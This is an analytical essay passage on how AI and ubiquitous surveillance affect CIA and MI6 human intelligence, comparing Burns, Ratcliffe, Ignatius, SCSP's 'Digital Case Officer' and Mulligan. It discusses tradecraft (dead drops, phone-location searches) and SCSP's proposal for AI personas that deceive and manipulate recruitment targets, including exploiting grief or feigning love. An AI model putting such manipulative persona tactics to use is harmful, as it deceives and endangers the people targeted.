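The committee asked Burns how he would prevent delays in adopting AI, given the agencies' habit of putting security before new technology, and how he would turn pilot projects into lasting tools. He replied that he would speed up the most important AI projects and build a mature infrastructure for them. He did not say how he would deal with the agencies' habit of putting security first.

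The reforms that followed are easier to list than to judge:

| Measure | Whom it mainly helps | Effort the CIA made public | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| China mission center, 2021 | Analysts and case officers | The only center for a single country | Better reporting on Chinese leaders' plans |
| Larger China share of the budget | Analysts and case officers | More than doubled in two years, by mid-2023 | The same, at a reasonable cost |
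| Technology mission center and first chief technology officer | Analysts and case officers | More partnerships with private companies | Tools that officers use in the field |
| Telegram video for Russians, 2023 | Case officers | 2.5 million views in the first week | Genuine new sources who stay safe |
| AI that digests large amounts of material | Analysts | New tools in development, some already in use | Faster and more accurate judgements |

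Almost everything in the third column measures effort rather than results. The China money, for instance, paid for collection, operations and analysis around the world, so we can't tell how much was spent on recruiting people. Burns liked to say that priorities aren't real unless budgets follow them. Budgets are good evidence of whether he meant what he said about China, but weak evidence of whether the spending worked. The closest he came to claiming a result was a brief remark at Aspen that the CIA had made progress after its losses in China.

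At Ditchley he also listed CIA Labs, which supports research with universities and companies, among the reforms and called it "another new program". But it predated his time as director. His Senate answers, written before he took office, already mentioned its "established relationships" with both.

A case officer normally makes the first approach to a potential source, while the local security service may be watching. The Telegram video let Russians make the first approach themselves, which spares an officer the early meetings. It told them how to contact the CIA safely on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach using software that hides their location. Burns thought that discontent with the war had created a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to recruit.

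The 2.5 million views are a poor measure of how well this worked. Journalists, curious people outside Russia and Russian counterintelligence officers could all have watched, and one viewer may account for several views. Some of those who made contact may have been Russian plants. Genuine volunteers would be in danger if the channel were not secure, and China reportedly broke into an earlier CIA communications system. Still, a single well-placed volunteer would justify the whole effort, and the CIA would have good reason to keep that person secret.

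### AI for the people who run sources

Burns was much more specific about how AI helps analysts. At Ditchley he said it could find patterns in more material than any human could read, and in the essay he wrote that AI "won't replace human analysts" but was "already empowering them". These claims are believable, but they don't address the surveillance problem he had just described.

Burns and Moore (2024) wrote in *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, a Financial Times article published on 7 September 2024, that their services were training AI "to help protect and 'red team' our own operations" so that the services could stay secret when they needed to. Red-teaming a plan means attacking it as an opponent would, to find its weaknesses first.

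They did not explain how, but the invented phone example suggests one way. Before a third meeting, planners could run the officer's movements through the search a hostile service might use. In that example, about 90 unrelated phones would match after two meetings and only about 16 after three. Planners might then cancel the third meeting or move it to a crowded station. AI could extend this test to cameras, card payments and travel records together, and try many possible plans.

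This test is the best reply to the objection about who owns the cameras, because it doesn't require the CIA to control them. It does depend on guessing correctly what the host records and how the host searches those records. If the guess is wrong, because the host has a database the CIA didn't know about, the test will pass a plan that gets a source caught. Burns and Moore said they were "training" the AI, but reported no results.

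On stage the same day, Moore, describing MI6's work rather than the CIA's, gave an example of AI helping with recruitment. Language models can sift through an "ocean of extremist bilge" on the internet and distil the vocabulary a case officer needs to approach someone in a terrorist group. This helps the officer prepare the approach but does not hide the meeting.

### Ratcliffe in 2026

John Ratcliffe, who succeeded Burns in January 2025, has put even more emphasis on technology. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, a speech prepared for a Washington audience on 30 June, Ratcliffe (2026) said that emerging technologies ranked with China as his top priority.

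Ratcliffe also said that before he took over, buying a piece of technology for the whole agency could take 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security checks. The Senate had asked Burns about this delay in 2021, so if Ratcliffe's figures are right, Burns had not solved it, though a new director has some reason to make the old arrangements look bad. Ratcliffe also gave figures for the CIA's effort since then, saying it had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and was moving towards finishing most of them within that time.

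Near the end, he said that both human and technical collection would require more CIA officers to be as comfortable with computer code as with running sources. He still expected the agency to handle human sources, and insisted that good intelligence would always need human judgement. But he did not repeat Burns's claim that only humans can collect some secrets, or mention the surveillance of officers abroad. The successes he described were the capture of Venezuela's president, the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites and the rescue of an American airman in Iran. He credited the rescue to a "technology-enabled search", and did not mention a human source in any of the three.

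## Whether AI will end, reshape or revive meetings between spies and sources

Burns expected case officers to keep meeting sources, at greater risk and with better tools. Others writing about the problem since 2023 disagree about how often officers will meet sources, how much of the work software can do, and whether AI will make the oldest methods more useful.

Few writers on this question were answering Burns, but two pieces respond to his Ditchley lecture. One is a July 2023 commentary by Emily Harding for C4ISRNET, a military technology news site. The other, The Cipher Brief's *How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI?*, is by an adviser to the software company Palantir. It mostly discusses using AI to declassify documents and mentions human intelligence in a single clause.

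### Fewer meetings

Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, agreed with Burns that tradecraft had to change, but was gloomier about the chances. He had called operating under constant surveillance very risky. She wrote that gathering information secretly was "becoming nearly impossible in heavily surveilled environments". She cited no failed operation, so this is a judgement and not a finding. (Federal Times carried the same commentary, which makes the two one witness.)

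She added that officers will have to seem to be in two places at once, or nowhere. An officer could try to seem to be in two places by leaving a phone at home with a colleague who keeps scrolling and messaging on it. This would avoid the silent phone that former officers call a tip-off. But if a street camera recognised the officer's face across town, the phone and camera records would contradict each other, which may look more suspicious than a silent phone.

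Harding complained that Burns had explained "the why, but not the how". She proposed that the agencies get new technology from industry faster and use it on a large scale. This is sensible, but, like Burns, she didn't explain how an officer would meet a source under camera surveillance.

David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, reached a similar view without mentioning Burns. "Human spies in the field will become rare", he wrote in a July 2025 column that the website Station HYPO reposted. He thought the CIA would still occasionally risk the lives of an officer and a source for something precious enough. He had spent weeks interviewing former CIA officers and had looked at nearly a dozen intelligence start-ups.

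Some of his evidence is new. FarSight, a model that combines gait, body and face recognition, was 83 per cent accurate at verifying a person from up to 1,000 metres away, and 65 per cent accurate with the face obscured. Verifying means checking whether someone is the person the system expects, which is easier than picking a stranger out of a city. The result therefore matters most for officers whom the local service already suspects. Ignatius also heard that the CIA once gave a network of sources in a Middle Eastern country phones that they were to switch on only when sending messages. The local service exposed the network by writing an algorithm to find rarely used phones.

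He also describes a case in which commercial data did reveal a secret. In 2016 Mike Yeagley, a data scientist, bought phone location data from Syria and looked for devices that had also spent time near Fort Bragg, the American special operations base. He found a cluster of them at a disused cement plant that was secretly a military headquarters. Yeagley warned the military, and Ignatius reports no case of an enemy doing the same, but the search showed that the method works.

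Several people Ignatius interviewed sell alternatives to human spying. Aaron Brown, a former case officer, founded a company that builds AI agents to search data for signs of an adversary's intentions. "No one said we have to collect intelligence only from humans", he told Ignatius. Brown reasons that once a leader decides something, somebody has to take a step that shows up in data. But before the invasion of Ukraine, the Americans could see many such steps and were still unsure in January 2022 whether Putin had decided to invade, so Brown's method seems better suited to detecting preparations than decisions.

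The column also suggests that the CIA is partly responsible for its own difficulty. Before Burns arrived, the agency had a working group on closed-circuit cameras, then one on ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS), and in 2018 it appointed Glenn Chafetz as its first chief of tradecraft. An instructor told Chafetz that new officers "still need to learn the basics", but Chafetz thought the basics might now expose operations.

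### Handing the work to software

SCSP wrote *The Digital Case Officer* after holding workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from AI companies. It does not set out to answer Burns, though SCSP quotes a 2024 remark about surveillance that it attributes to the CIA director, an office he then held. Under its proposal, software would do much of the work before a meeting and some of the work afterwards:

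1. **Finding.** The software searches social media, professional forums, leaked files and commercial data for people with access to secrets. It scores each of them on suitability, access and motivation.
2. **Assessing.** It builds a psychological profile from the person's online traces, looking for debts, grievances and beliefs.
3. **Approaching.** It invents a persona with a back story and social media accounts, and chats with the target for weeks or months. One system could hold hundreds of these conversations at once.
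4. **Recruiting.** It frames the request to suit the target's grievances, drawing on precedents such as whistleblowers' accounts.
5. **Handling.** It gives the source security advice, watches their online behaviour for signs of stress, adjusts payments and checks reports as they arrive, so that the officer can ask better questions.

People would still make the final choice of target, decide whether to recruit, and approve dangerous tasks and any other step with serious legal, diplomatic or moral risks. A second officer would check each operation for counterintelligence problems. SCSP thinks building deep trust will always take a human.

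The paper includes a short story, written by a language model, about how this might look in 2028. A system called MARA identifies a frustrated researcher in a foreign ministry and, with a case officer's permission, chats with the researcher on a technical message board for about a week. The officer then takes over and meets the researcher in person, posing as a visiting corporate recruiter, while MARA supplies prompts through a wearable device.

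Even in this story, the officer and the source eventually meet in person. Software replaces the first few meetings, as the CIA's Telegram video was meant to do. But the story doesn't explain how the recruiter's identity would survive a check of phone and card records, or how the pair would avoid the cameras.

Approaching people on a large scale also increases the risk of exposure. Suppose each target has a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of reporting the approach. An officer who approaches 10 people has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one report. Software that approaches 300 would prompt six reports on average. If its personas share turns of phrase or network addresses, one report could help the other side find the rest. SCSP itself expects hostile services to search their own cleared staff for the same weaknesses. If the CIA's software can detect an official's unhappiness, that official's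 own security office may detect it too and could use the person as bait.

Brown imagines going further, with a "Case Officer in a Box", an offline device running a language model that someone could leave anywhere for a source to talk to. No officer would have to be there, so there would be no meeting for a camera to record. The source would still have to go to the box and trust it. "No one is going to put their life in the hands of a bot", Cooper Wimmer, a former CIA recruiter, told Ignatius. Wimmer meant that the source would suspect a trap set by their own country's security service. Brown agrees that recruiting someone will probably always require another person.

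*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, sets out a broader plan for AI but doesn't discuss recruiting or meeting sources. It would replace the traditional sequence of collecting, processing, analysing and distributing intelligence with teams of people and AI systems. AI would first automate routine work, then collaborate with officers, and finally help them shape what adversaries do. All three authors have worked on the future of the CIA's digital directorate.

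Their plan would let teams make decisions within their own missions without referring them upwards, under general human oversight. This would matter a good deal if the CIA applied it to sources. SCSP wants senior officers to approve each recruitment. Speed helps an analyst with a deadline, who can correct a mistake in the next draft, but a wrong decision about a source can't be corrected that way. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, worries instead that a service that tries to shape events may stop giving policymakers objective analysis of them.

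The head of MI6 also expects AI to assist officers. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) said her service would use it "to augment, not replace, our human skills". She has recruited and run sources in hostile territory and was previously MI6's head of technology. She acknowledged that every digital trace affects the safety of officers and sources. She also said that her officers would become as comfortable with computer code as with human sources, much as Ratcliffe said of the CIA six months later. Metreweli had recently met a foreign source who had worked with MI6 for decades. That is an encouraging sign that such relationships can last, but she did not indicate how the two sides had kept in touch.

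### Mulligan's case for the old methods

Mulligan quotes Ignatius but predicts the opposite, and he does not mention Burns. He argues in the same CIA journal that AI will make human intelligence more valuable, for three largely separate reasons.

The first is scarcity. Satellite pictures once required a space programme, and now anyone can order them. If AI does the same for other kinds of technical collection, every government will have good collection tools and none will gain much advantage from them. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers who adopted statistical models in the 1980s made fortunes until everyone had the models. The advantage then returned to people who could see that a horse was unwell.

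His second reason is that AI can fake communications. Suppose a hostile government uses AI to generate ten fake phone calls for every important one its officials make. An eavesdropper who collected them all couldn't tell which were real. A human source could know which calls really happened, even without knowing what the officials said.

The third concerns how officers and sources communicate. Deepfakes, which are convincing artificial images, video or voices, give people reason to distrust anything they receive electronically, and AI may also help attackers get around encryption. Mulligan therefore expects renewed use of brief meetings, brush passes (two people handing something over as they walk past each other) and dead drops (one person leaving an item in an agreed place for the other to collect later). Defense One (2026) described this as a possible return to some of espionage's oldest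 methods, though Mulligan points out that electronic communication never replaced them.

The third reason is weaker than the other two. A message signed with a secret digital key can already show who sent it, however good deepfakes become, unless someone has stolen the key or broken into the device. A dead drop has a similar weakness, because a local service that catches the source and learns the hiding place can leave its own material there. A personal meeting is better proof of who is talking, but it again exposes the spy and the source to surveillance cameras.

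The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* gives a shorter version of the same argument, but it follows Mulligan's article too closely to count as independent support.

### Whether Burns and Mulligan can both be right

Burns thought surveillance endangered meetings between spies and sources. Mulligan accepts the danger, writing that an officer "cannot meet an agent if that meeting will be recorded". He expects AI to search video and audio automatically and flag a possible brush pass as it happens.

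He replies that software can't distinguish two people who behave identically. Scores of people in any city drop paper cups in the street every day. An officer who has glued a memory card inside a cup can toss it away like everyone else, but one who sets it down carefully, for fear of losing the card, may attract attention. A security service can't investigate everyone who litters, but it can, as Mulligan says, investigate every piece of litter dropped by someone it already suspects.

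The scheme therefore depends on cover. Mulligan wants more officers under non-official cover, who might pose as business people and have no visible link to an embassy. But Ignatius reports that these officers have become easier to spot too, because they need an online history without gaps. If he is right, the officers who could safely drop the cup also need the identities that are hardest to build.

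Mulligan has a better case when the job is small. The phone search described earlier looks for two people in the same place at the same time. With a dead drop, the source might come a week after the officer, so the service would have to consider everyone who passed in that week. Repeated drops would shorten the list of suspects, and Chafetz warns that cameras would record both people's movements before and after each drop. Still, a dead drop in a busy place should be harder to detect than an hour-long meeting in a café.

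An officer and a source can exchange a document or a list of questions in a paper cup, but the officer can't use one to persuade a frightened official to start spying or to see that a source has begun to lie. Burns may well be right about long meetings in Beijing, and Mulligan about quick exchanges with a source who already knows the routine, or about meetings in countries with fewer cameras. But the officials Burns most wanted to reach work in Beijing and Moscow, and officers would have to persuade any new recruits among them.

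Mulligan is also closer to Ignatius than his reply suggests. As a rough rule, a meeting is worth holding only if

$$V > p \times C$$

where *V* is the value of what the source can provide, *p* is the chance that the meeting exposes them, and *C* is the harm if it does. Mulligan argues that AI will raise *V*. Burns, Harding and Ignatius are mainly concerned with *p*. If *V* doubles while *p* triples, officers should hold fewer meetings, even though each successful one is worth more than before. Mulligan accepts that the total supply of human intelligence may fall, and Ignatius accepts that some secrets will justify the risk. The real disagreement is about which quantity will grow faster, and neither has figures for that.

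### How many secrets are worth the risk

For many subjects, *V* may be falling. According to CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, information was scarce enough in the early post-Cold War years to justify putting lives in grave danger, but now "Information is cheap" and true secrets are much rarer. On this view, the hard part is making sense of what is already available, and services may have to get used to working with little concealment.

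Strider Technologies, a company that studies Chinese public records, showed Ignatius how a researcher in the West was linked, through a Chinese talent recruitment programme, to a front company for China's Ministry of State Security. An intelligence service might once have needed a human source to learn that. But China is now restricting more of its data, and public records are unlikely to contain a decision that a leader has told only three people about.

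The Cipher Brief's *The Enduring Value of HUMINT in Countering Russia and China* defends human sources with the case of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and MI6. His reports on Soviet missiles helped American analysts understand what their spy planes had photographed in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union executed him the following year, so his case also shows that spying was dangerous for sources long before AI-enabled surveillance.

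The essay's more recent example is less convincing. It cites reports that the CIA's removal of its Kremlin source in 2017 "effectively blinded" American intelligence to Putin's inner circle. American intelligence probably did lose insight into Putin's thinking, but it was not blind, since it warned accurately about Ukraine less than five years later.

### Who bears the risk

The source would suffer most of the harm but is seldom the one who decides to hold the meeting, which the symbol *C* does not reflect.

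SCSP discusses the ethics more than the other writers do. Its appendix on running sources says that a service should make sure sources understand the dangers, avoid pressing them into extreme risks, and get them or their families out if exposure is near. It adds that this duty continues after the sources stop spying.

UTS makes these obligations harder to meet. An officer in 1980 could tell a source roughly what would happen if someone saw them together. Today neither the officer nor the source knows which cameras recorded the meeting, how long the footage will be kept, or what software will be able to find in it ten years from now. The source accepts a risk that the service can't estimate and that continues after the source quits.

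AI could also weaken sources' consent when they are recruited. SCSP warns that software might work out that exploiting a bereavement is the quickest way to recruit someone, or might pretend to be in love with them. A source who later discovers that a trusted friend was a program may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. SCSP also asks whether the programmer, the supervising officer or the head of the agency would be responsible if a source recruited this way were executed. It proposes making a named officer answerable for each operation.

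Some of Mulligan's proposals would move risk from officers to sources. He suggests letting an AI system deal first with strangers who walk in offering secrets, since many are unstable or working for the other side. That protects the officer, but a genuine volunteer may have only one chance to be believed. He also suggests using small drones to check that sources work where they say they do, which he calls cheap and deniable. The CIA could deny involvement, but a security service that noticed a drone following one of its own officials would want to find out why that official was being watched.

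SCSP's safeguards are mostly ways for an agency to supervise itself. Its model sentence for reporting to overseers would give the number of operations, recruitments and compliance problems ("all remediated"), but not the number of sources arrested. A separate annual report would include "outcomes", but SCSP doesn't specify whether that means what happened to the operation or to the source.
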